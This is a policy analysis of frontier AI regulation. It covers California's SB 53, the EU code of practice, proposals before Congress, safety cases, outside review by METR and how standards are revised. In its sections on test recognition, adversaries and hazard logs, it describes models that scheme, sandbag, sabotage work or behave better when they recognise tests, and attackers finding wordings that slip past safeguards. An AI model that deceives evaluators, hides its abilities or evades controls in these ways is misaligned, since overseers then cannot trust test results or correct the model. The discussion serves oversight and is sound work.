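The code generally requires outside evaluation, except when a company's model is comparable to one already considered safe enough or when the company can't find qualified evaluators. Both exceptions are sensible in principle, but they leave the company to decide how similar the two models are and how hard it has to look for an evaluator.

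Only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to them. A signatory to the code is presumed neither compliant nor non-compliant. It can use its adherence as evidence of compliance, and the Commission must consider its commitments when setting a fine.

For frontier models this may be an advantage, because the developer has to keep defending its judgment and can't rely on outdated tests. The drawback is that developers can't know in advance whether following the code will be enough.

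| | California and New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Published framework | Published framework, from 2028 | Framework sent to the AI Office |
| Evidence about a particular model | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments | Detailed model report |
| Argument that this model's risk is acceptable | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Outside check | Optional, but the developer discloses whether it used one | Annual compliance audit | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions |
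| Official approval before release | No | No | No |

### Trust, but verify

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing the stricter bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law as a response to a dilemma. If lawmakers act before they understand the risks, they may lock in ineffective rules, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies then check what the companies say, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules.

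The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that usually favours light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

So far, California's SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and the attorney general could seek internal documents in a lawsuit. But it doesn't give any state agency the power to test a model or demand the full results behind a published summary. An official who doubts the 1.8 score would have to wait for a whistleblower or an incident, or find enough evidence to sue.

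Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports so that the serious ones get attention. The level of detail may matter most. If officials accept a page of general principles, the duty to follow the framework will require little of developers. If they demand every test question, developers could use the redaction rules to withhold much of that material, sometimes for good security reasons.

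They also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These critics are sympathetic, and some now have a closer interest in the outcome. Since the study, one has joined the state office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic.

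California has begun to strengthen verification. SB 813, originally a safe harbour proposal, now creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors. Courts can treat an audit as relevant to liability but not conclusive. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register for AI auditors from 2029. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), neither law requires developers to have an audit. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials to recommend whether to make independent verification compulsory, among other measures.

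### How good the frameworks are

If the law holds developers to their own frameworks, its effect depends largely on what they have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of these frameworks. It covers twelve companies that published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024.

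The team scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, covering how a company finds risks, how it analyses them and decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who in the company makes and checks the decisions. For each of the 780 scores, one per company and criterion, the team gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

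Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, which the team called the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
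| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is probably the most useful result for lawmakers. It suggests that companies could improve a lot without new science, especially in governance, where they can borrow practices from other industries. The low ceiling for risk analysis suggests that nobody yet does it well. A lawmaker could reasonably require a named risk officer and an internal audit now, while leaving developers to debate how to estimate the chance of a biological attack.

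Several of the weaknesses would also undermine a safety case. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. SB 53 should make that harder because it requires developers to publish a justification for such changes.

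Some companies also measure their models' risk against that of competitors' models. Suppose three developers each promise only that a new model won't add much to the danger from models already on sale. Each release then raises the baseline for the next, and all three can keep their promises while the total danger grows.

These scores need some caution because SaferAI based its criteria on its own earlier proposal, so they partly measure how far companies agreed with it. The team acknowledges that scoring involves judgment, that the criteria reward the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and that a company may do more or less in practice than it has written down. The frameworks also date from before the new laws took full effect. The median of 18 percent shows how little an outsider could hold companies to, but it doesn't mean that they do 18 percent of what safety requires.

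Other ratings are similar. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. A tracker of promises made at the Seoul summit gave Anthropic a B minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. These organisations all campaign or advise on AI safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated observers would be.

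### When the company writes its own test

Critics object that these laws let companies decide how their own products are judged. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU code, has argued for outside evaluation, saying that companies should not "grade their own homework".

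SB 53 lets a developer choose the threshold for dangerous capabilities, the test that shows whether a model has crossed it, the safeguards that follow, and the kinds of modification that require a new report. The developer can also change its framework if a result is inconvenient. The attorney general can punish a developer for breaking its commitments but has no clear way to do so if the commitments are weak.

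The usual defense of letting developers write their own safety frameworks is that nobody else knows enough to do it. This is partly true, since developers see their models' new abilities before anyone else does. Publishing the frameworks also lets researchers, journalists and competitors compare them, as SaferAI did, and can embarrass a company whose framework is weak.

But knowing how to design a biological trial doesn't give a company any special authority to decide how much epidemic risk the public should bear. If lawmakers set the highest tolerable probability of an epidemic themselves, the developer would have to show how its score of 1.8 relates to that limit, and a reviewer could challenge the assumptions it used. Under SB 53, a developer can keep the assumptions behind its threshold private.

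### The proposals before Congress

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to have a framework, let alone a safety case. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

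The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that would have replaced differing state rules with uniform national ones. The original bill required model cards, risk management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. The bill is the closest of the three to the state laws, although the power to block a model goes well beyond them.

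Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have the government set safety standards that models must meet. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release.

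Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), registered evaluators would periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The evaluators would have to report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The draft would also override some state laws.

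| Proposal | What a developer needs before release | Who evaluates the model | When the government can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Independent verification organisations | If the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator's approval | Independent verification organisations | By refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | A model that meets government standards | Government evaluators | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
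| Anthropic's draft | No general approval | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of specified catastrophes |

The important difference between the two proposals is who has to prove their case when the evidence is unclear. Suppose evaluators find the model's 1.8 score worrying but can't agree on what it means. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to persuade the regulator before release, so the uncertainty would normally delay the model. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could normally release the model unless the government established a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

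Anthropic told AFP that its proposal lets the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" (The Standard, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Hashim (2026) counters in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the proposal is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

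Of the four, the MONITOR Act leaves the most obvious place for a safety case, because applicants have to give the regulator a reason to grant them a licence. The regulator could ask for a structured argument, as the British offshore regulator does, or for a list of test scores. If it asked only for scores, it would have to keep replacing the tests, as it would any fixed requirement.

The form of the government's standards would matter just as much under the SAFE AI Act. A standard that prescribed a passing score would leave little room for a safety case. The standard could instead specify the hazards a developer must address and the quality of evidence it must provide, much as UL 4600 does for self-driving vehicles. The developer would then make its own argument, and the government's evaluators could check that argument against the standard.

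The draft would also let the government require specified levels of human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow. A developer would then have to show how it controls its research as well as how it tests the finished model. Although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

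## Who judges a safety case, and by what test

The proposals before Congress differ on who would examine a developer's evidence, from government officials to evaluators the developer pays. The choice matters because a developer has little reason to write a good safety case if it doesn't expect a competent person to read it.

### Four ways to arrange the review

Suppose the developer in the biological example writes a safety case arguing that a model with a score of 1.8 is safe to release. The law could let the developer certify its own model based on that document, as most providers of hiring software may do under the EU AI Act. This costs the public almost nothing, and the people judging the safety case know the model better than anyone. But they also want to release it, and even honest staff can miss their own mistakes. Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers,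 the filters that screen for dangerous requests, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The law could instead let the regulator ask for the safety case, as the American SELF DRIVE bill would. A few specialists could then concentrate on the models that look most dangerous. But the regulator might not use this power. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not done so.

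A third option is compulsory review by an outside body. The best-documented reviews of frontier AI so far come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, although companies take part voluntarily. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October 2026, about eleven weeks, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. At that pace, six reviews a year would take 66 weeks and require two full-time teams, and a complete safety case raises many more questions.

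A reviewer's independence is harder to secure than its funding. METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its workstreams in 2026, including risk assessment. That is 1 percent of annual revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold. But a reviewer that depends on a company for access or fees may soften its criticism. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its relationships with the companies shaped the process and some of the wording.

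Finally, the law can forbid release until the regulator accepts the safety case, as British offshore law does for new platforms. Unclear evidence then delays the release, which gives the developer a strong reason to make its argument convincing. But the regulator needs a permanent expert staff, and a backlog would put pressure on officials to accept weak arguments.

| Arrangement | Cost of review | Delay to release | Expertise needed | Likely failure |
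|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer certifies itself | The developer's staff time | Little | Already inside the company | Staff overlook or excuse problems that would delay the release |
| Regulator may ask for the safety case | A few specialists | None unless the regulator steps in | Enough to choose the right safety cases and judge them | The regulator asks only after an accident |
| Outside body reviews it | Fees or grants for a specialist team | Weeks or months if the review comes before release | Testing, statistics and knowledge of frontier models | The reviewer softens its criticism to keep its access or its client |
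| Regulator must accept it | A permanent expert staff | Months, or longer with a backlog | The same skills, plus the authority to refuse | Officials accept weak arguments to clear the queue |

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, describe a process in which a writer sends the safety case to a red team, whose job is to find faults. If the red team approves the case, a decision-maker considers it. Either the red team or the decision-maker can send it back with comments. They expect the process to be most useful inside companies for now. A law could keep the same roles but put the red team outside the company and give the decision to a regulator. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge a dispute between specialists, but it wouldn't have to find every fault itself.

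### What the reviewer checks

A reviewer starts with the top claim, the statement that the safety case has to establish. This claim should specify an outcome, a period and a probability limit, because "the model is safe" is too vague to check. For example, the claim could be that the model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people in its first year.

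The risk limit needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for worse outcomes. They cite aviation's risk matrix, which has five levels of severity and five of likelihood, so that regulators can accept a minor problem at a frequency they would not accept for a disaster. They give 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use. The sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues used one in ten million per year. For a system in use for one year, these limits differ by a factor of 10,000, so a developer that can choose its own limit may be able to decide the result.

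The reviewer then examines each inference. Clymer and colleagues set out the steps in an "inability argument", which claims that a model is too weak to cause a disaster even without safeguards. For a biological weapon, the developer has to show that:

- a model that fails certain harmless tasks could not help to build the weapon
- the model fails those tasks even after training on examples of people doing them
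- such training would have revealed the ability if the model had it
- the model will remain incapable for as long as the company keeps it in use
- the testers can find nearly as many routes to harm as a real attacker could

The argument fails if any of these five steps is wrong. If the reviewer is 95 percent confident in each step, and the doubts are independent, they can be 77 percent confident that all five hold (0.95 to the fifth power).

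The reviewer also needs to judge the quality of the evidence, including who ran the tests, how long they tried, which version of the model they used and whether the tests can still detect differences in ability. Anthropic's best tests of research ability had "saturated" by August 2026, according to the same blogger's commentary. Models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer show that the models' abilities fell short of a dangerous level.

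The reviewer also looks for defeaters, specific reasons the argument might be wrong. Some undermine the evidence. For example, the volunteers in the biological trial may have had one afternoon, while an attacker has months. Others undermine an inference, for example because the model may help most with a stage the trial left out. A defeater can also contradict the claim directly, for example if police find that a suspect used the model to solve a problem in making a weapon.

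The author can answer a defeater with new evidence or by narrowing the claim. If neither works, the safety case should leave the defeater open and state how much doubt it adds. That doubt can matter more than the headline figure:

Risk = (1 − q) × p + q × r

Here q is the chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, p is the risk if the argument is sound, and r is the risk if it is flawed. In an invented example, a developer calculates a risk of one in a million. A reviewer puts the chance of a serious flaw at 5 percent, and the risk in that case at one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000, roughly fifty times the developer's figure. More tests of the same kind would barely change this result, because almost all the risk comes from the possible flaw.

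### One risk report, step by step

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest published equivalents to a safety case for a frontier model. A section of its February 2026 report concerned automated research and development (R&D), the danger that AI takes over AI research and produces powerful systems faster than people can make them safe. METR (2026) published a review of that section on 8 May. The review shows how the checks work in practice:

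1. The top claim was that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. "Low" is not a number, so a reviewer has to ask what chance Anthropic meant and why it was tolerable.
2. The claim had a limited scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that it did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview, so by the time the review appeared, it no longer covered the company's most capable model.
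3. The evidence included a survey. METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys, meaning answers whose confidence matches how often they are right.
4. The inference relied too heavily on the absence of full automation. METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work, and that this could also add to the risk.
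5. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

This verdict meant that the argument did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, not that the risk was high. METR had found a defeater for the evidence and another for the inference. It published one review of the report as it stood on 27 April and another that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make.

A reviewer can accept a developer's evidence but reject its reasoning. METR has assessed the two separately, for instance in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places.

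### Hearing the argument against release

A reviewer who reads only the developer's argument may not notice what it leaves out, a concern Leveson raised about safety cases in general. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators also review a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. They compare the process to putting the AI system on trial.

The two sides would exchange several rounds of arguments and meet in person, and the regulator would then weigh both cases and decide. Clymer and colleagues take the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration as a partial model. These committees include outside experts, often let members of the public take part, and hold formal votes. Their discussions go on the public record unless they involve confidential commercial information. Regulators would also fund the opposing experts so that at least as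 much skilled effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

For the biological example, the risk case might start with a person who has a free year, a small laboratory and several AI models. Its writers would look for the easiest route to a weapon and ask whether the developer's trial would have detected the model's help. If they found a plausible route that the trial could not detect, the developer would have to respond, even without proof that an attack is likely.

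Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of using risk cases alongside safety cases. They note that Clymer and colleagues cover the idea only briefly, that the British Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. This history is a reason for caution, but a ministry's decision not to replace one document with another is weak evidence against a regulator considering both. Nobody has tested the combination on a frontier model. Since it could double the expert work, a regulator might start with the few models whose failure would do the most damage.

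### What frontier AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" while leaving out much of the work that supports one in other industries.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that developers concentrate on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights confirm only part of that. In published work on frontier AI, the argument is usually that a finished model is safe because testers could not find a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to cover development as well, including what the developer removed from the training data and whether managers considered the dangers of a new design before the company built it. They also want it to continue through deployment until the company retires the model.

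Feakins and colleagues also want developers to look for hazards more systematically. Much of the research covers only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But the same fault can cause harm on very different scales. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a slightly wrong goal learned in training becomes a hazard only when someone can foresee billions in losses. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can cause psychological harm long before it contributes to a catastrophe.

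Other industries keep a hazard log, which lists every known danger and can include who is assigned to deal with it. They also record the remaining risk, and a named person or organisation decides whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues show how this could work for chemical and biological weapons. In their example, the developer can't remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also makes the model reason about safety rules before answering. The person responsible then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including any extra sycophancy that the refusal training causes.

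This example is better as a template than as evidence of safety, because it doesn't estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk. Elsewhere, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Even after that large improvement, a rate just under 1 percent could mean thousands of incidents a day if it carried over to a model doing a million tasks daily. The reviewer would have to ask whether real tasks resemble the tests, and whether the model behaves the same way in both.

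### When a model can recognise a test

Test results support a safety case only if behaviour in tests is a good guide to behaviour in use. A warehouse robot's camera detects a person the same way in a trial as in use, but a language model may pick up signs that a scenario is artificial. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, even thousands of tests without a failure are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

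A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the tests. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model would sabotage its users' work when it had the opportunity. If such a model could not recognise tests, thorough testing would almost certainly expose it, so a clean result would reduce the reviewer's estimate to nearly zero. But if it had a 90 percent chance of recognising the tests and behaving well throughout, a clean result would reduce the estimate only to about 9 percent.

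Models might also hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for this, Clymer and colleagues recommend using human demonstrations to train the model on a harmless equivalent of the dangerous task, then seeing whether its score rises quickly. They warn that this check is imperfect, since the demonstrations may not match how the model would do the task, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

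The reviewer can respond by giving more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. For example, if a model has no access to a company's payment system and can't get round that restriction, it can't use the system to steal, whatever it has noticed about its tests.

### Accidents and adversaries

Some AI safety researchers object that safety cases were developed for accidents, while many of the worst AI risks involve an adversary, either a person misusing the model or the model itself. Unlike a worn brake, an adversary looks for the moment when a failure would do the most harm. If one wording in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will rarely stumble on it, but an attacker can search for it, use it every time and share it with others. An average failure rate from random tests is then almost irrelevant.

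These critics also point out that safety cases have a much shorter record in security than in engineering. Feakins and colleagues agree that safety and security cases have historically been separate, and cite research on the practical difficulties of moving from one to the other. Ryan Greenblatt, another critic they discuss, thinks developers should spend their time collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

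Clymer and colleagues offer a more direct answer by distinguishing four kinds of argument. A diamond may be safe from a robber because he is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he doesn't steal (trustworthiness) or because the head of the security company says it is safe (deference). Control arguments are designed for an adversary. They assume that some models and users will try their best available strategy to cause a catastrophe, so the developer has to show that a capable red team, making the same assumption, could not get past the restrictions. The red team may still miss a strategy that works.

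Defenders of safety cases can also argue that a developer's inability to produce a convincing one is useful information. If nobody can explain why a highly capable model won't turn against its users, the law should not let a list of completed tests hide that. Critics worry that a regulator facing commercial or military pressure would lower its standards, and that a broad power to decide what is convincing makes this easier than a fixed rule would.

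A fixed list of precautions isn't obviously better than a safety case against an attacker who can read the list. The objection is a stronger reason to change what counts as evidence than to abandon the safety case. For adversarial risks, a reviewer should care less about the average failure rate than about the most successful attack that skilled testers found, how much effort it took, and how quickly the developer would detect and stop it.

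### Evidence that outside review helps

The clearest evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

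The difference matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it found that the report understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

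No outside reader could have found this discrepancy from the public report, so the review added something that transparency alone had not. The review came about twelve weeks after the report. If the law had required acceptance before release, the developer would have had to resolve the disagreement first.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR's team. One index of test scores gave about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A reviewer who doesn't know the true figure can therefore still show that a developer has expressed too much confidence.

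The public has to trust much of this without seeing the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and where they mattered, but readers can't check whether it interpreted the hidden evidence correctly.

Reviewers' access also limits what they can find. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can test its reasoning but are unlikely to discover evidence that the developer left out.

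In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment after seeing unredacted drafts. It objected in another review, which suggests that it doesn't just endorse whatever it receives. But all these reviews involve one experienced evaluator and a company that chose to cooperate. They show that outside review can work, but not how it would go with a developer that resented it.

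#### How often qualified judges agree

A reviewer's verdict is less useful if another qualified reviewer would have reached the opposite one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured a related kind of agreement. It collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and tested how often AI models preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers. The best model matched the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for a human expert and 50 percent for guessing.

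The human figure probably overstates how often experts agree in general. Anthropic explains in a summary of the study that people often disagree about research proposals, so the team looked for pairs of proposals on which they agreed. Even on those pairs, an expert would disagree with the others' judgment nearly a quarter of the time.

TASTE did not test safety case review. Choosing the more promising of two research ideas is a different task from finding a flaw in an argument, and a safety case reviewer can ask the author for more evidence. But the study gives lawmakers a reason not to rely on a single reviewer or assume that AI can replace scarce experts. It also counts against using a deference argument now, because such an argument requires AI advisers whose safety judgments are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers.

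#### Producing the evidence first

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that the discussion of auditors and safety cases has started in the wrong place, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra argues that outside investigators should first work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. They should publish as much of the evidence as possible so that other companies can copy good methods, independent scientists can challenge the conclusions, and everyone can see which evaluators are competent.

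This is a good argument against treating review as a formality, but legislators don't have to wait until the science is settled. Requiring a safety case can reveal which claims lack evidence, and the regulator can then ask for the missing research. Cotra's proposal is also a useful check on the reviewers, because without published evidence, a friendly evaluator could issue as confident a verdict as a rigorous one.

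### What a standard can settle

A standard could set the minimum evidence for each common type of argument, so that reviewers don't have to negotiate the basics each time. They would still have to judge whether a particular argument is convincing. For an inability argument, the minimum might include the number of attempts, the testers' skills and time, the results of training the model on the task, and any signs that the model recognised the test. The developer would have to report every relevant test, including those with unfavourable results, and couldn't use a saturated test to show that a model lacks an ability.

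The amount of evidence required could rise with the severity of the possible harm. Feakins and colleagues cite the car industry's ISO 26262, which defines safety integrity levels that determine how rigorously engineers must control a hazard. They acknowledge long-standing reservations about such levels, but think an equivalent for frontier AI could make expectations clearer. A developer would then need much less evidence about the risk of drafting mistakes in a customer-service model than about the risk of a model helping someone with a biological weapon.

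The standard could also define what makes a reviewer independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. The standard could add that the developer may not choose the reviewer on its own, make payment depend on the result or veto the conclusions. Some redactions are legitimate, so the reviewer should be free to say which conclusions rely on redacted evidence, and the regulator should be able to read that evidence in full. Anthropic has begun giving METR staff employee-like access, but the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can change it in ways that it couldn't if the law required it.

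Confidence is the easiest of these matters to standardise. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list how to quantify it as an open problem, so a standard shouldn't demand false precision. But it could require a central estimate, a range, the chance that the true value is beyond the legal or company limit, and a list of unanswered defeaters. Reviewers who disagree could record their own estimates. The public and confidential versions would have to express the same degree of certainty. This rule would have prevented Anthropic from telling the public that the acceleration was below a factor of two while telling its reviewers that it might plausibly be higher.

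## How standards are revised, and how a revision takes legal effect

A standard that sets the minimum evidence for a safety case goes out of date when attackers find new methods or models start to recognise the tests. Somebody has to notice and revise it. Lawmakers then have to decide when the new version binds a developer, and what happens to products and safety cases that relied on the old one.

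### The learning loop

Suppose a standard on warehouse robots calls for 3,000 staged approaches by people who are standing or walking. Three makers pass the test and cite the result in their safety cases. Over the next year, their robots hit five workers who were kneeling to reach a low shelf. The standard improves only if several people act in turn:

1. The makers and employers report the five collisions, along with near misses and other data from robots in use.
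2. Investigators compare the reports with the safety cases and find that all three makers relied on trials with upright people.
3. The committee adds kneeling people to the trials.
4. Each maker rechecks its safety case against the new text. One had tested kneeling people anyway and changes nothing. The others run new trials and slow their robots down until they have the results.

Safety cases help with the second step because they record why each maker thought its evidence was sufficient. If the makers had only pass certificates, investigators would have to work out for themselves which assumption had failed. A regulator who has reviewed twenty safety cases also knows which kinds of evidence reviewers keep rejecting, and can tell the committee before anyone gets hurt.

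For frontier AI, the reporting step is weak in most countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information through August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Insurers could supply some of the missing data. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared database of incidents and encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Standards bodies would then update their standards as trends appear. The Closed Claims Project did something similar in American medicine, pooling malpractice claims and using them to develop advice on good practice. Trout and colleagues credit this advice with helping to reduce deaths sharply. But claims data leave out near misses and any harm that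 nobody claims for, so they can't replace a legal duty to report.

Useful evidence can also arrive too late for the committee. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points to two recent classifications of attacks on AI agents that appeared after the drafting cycle for the European cybersecurity standard on high-risk AI, and the working drafts did not yet reflect them. A committee has to stop collecting evidence at some point to publish, so it needs a firm date for starting the next revision.

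### Revising the UN's self-driving rules

The countries behind the UN's self-driving vehicle rules are building such a loop before Regulation No. 185 takes effect. Before the June 2026 vote, their drafting group listed matters to revisit, including software updates and the practical side of in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The guidance document that accompanies the rules is the easiest text to change. It introduces no new obligations, so correcting it doesn't make any vehicle illegal. One proposed revision, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, replaces a vague sentence about monitoring with wording that distinguishes indicators of how safely the vehicle drives from measures of whether the manufacturer's safety management system works. An authority that reads the new wording will know to ask for both sets of figures.

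Countries need time to agree even on guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that some countries wanted to finish the document early, while others feared that a new timetable would jeopardise their national consultations. The World Forum may adopt the document in March 2027, so if the Regulation takes effect at the end of January, the first applicants will have to work from a draft.

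In October 2026 the forum's working party on automated vehicles also started a series of workshops on applying the rules. Participants compare interpretations and good practice, and authorities that read a requirement differently can now settle the difference there. Participants can also send proposed amendments to the drafting group, with China and Britain acting as the link between it and the workshops.

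According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission's candidate amendments of October 2026 would explicitly link monitoring results to corrective action and to a review of the vehicle's approval. They would also add leading indicators of safety, which can include near misses, and objective criteria for classifying events. Other proposals cover confidentiality when authorities share data, and a recovery plan in case a whole fleet fails at once.

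Britain's list of defects in the rules includes a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence" and reporting templates that divide vehicle damage into conflicting categories. This matters because if two manufacturers classify the same kind of crash differently, nobody can combine their reports to see a pattern.

Binding amendments will take years. Under its mandate, the drafting group is expected to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. The forum then has to vote, and governments get time to object. The forum amended 21 other UN Regulations in March 2026, and those changes were provisionally due to take effect on 2 October, almost seven months later. If the forum adopted the final self-driving amendments in March 2029, they would take effect at about the end of September 2029, three years after the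 Commission proposed its candidates.

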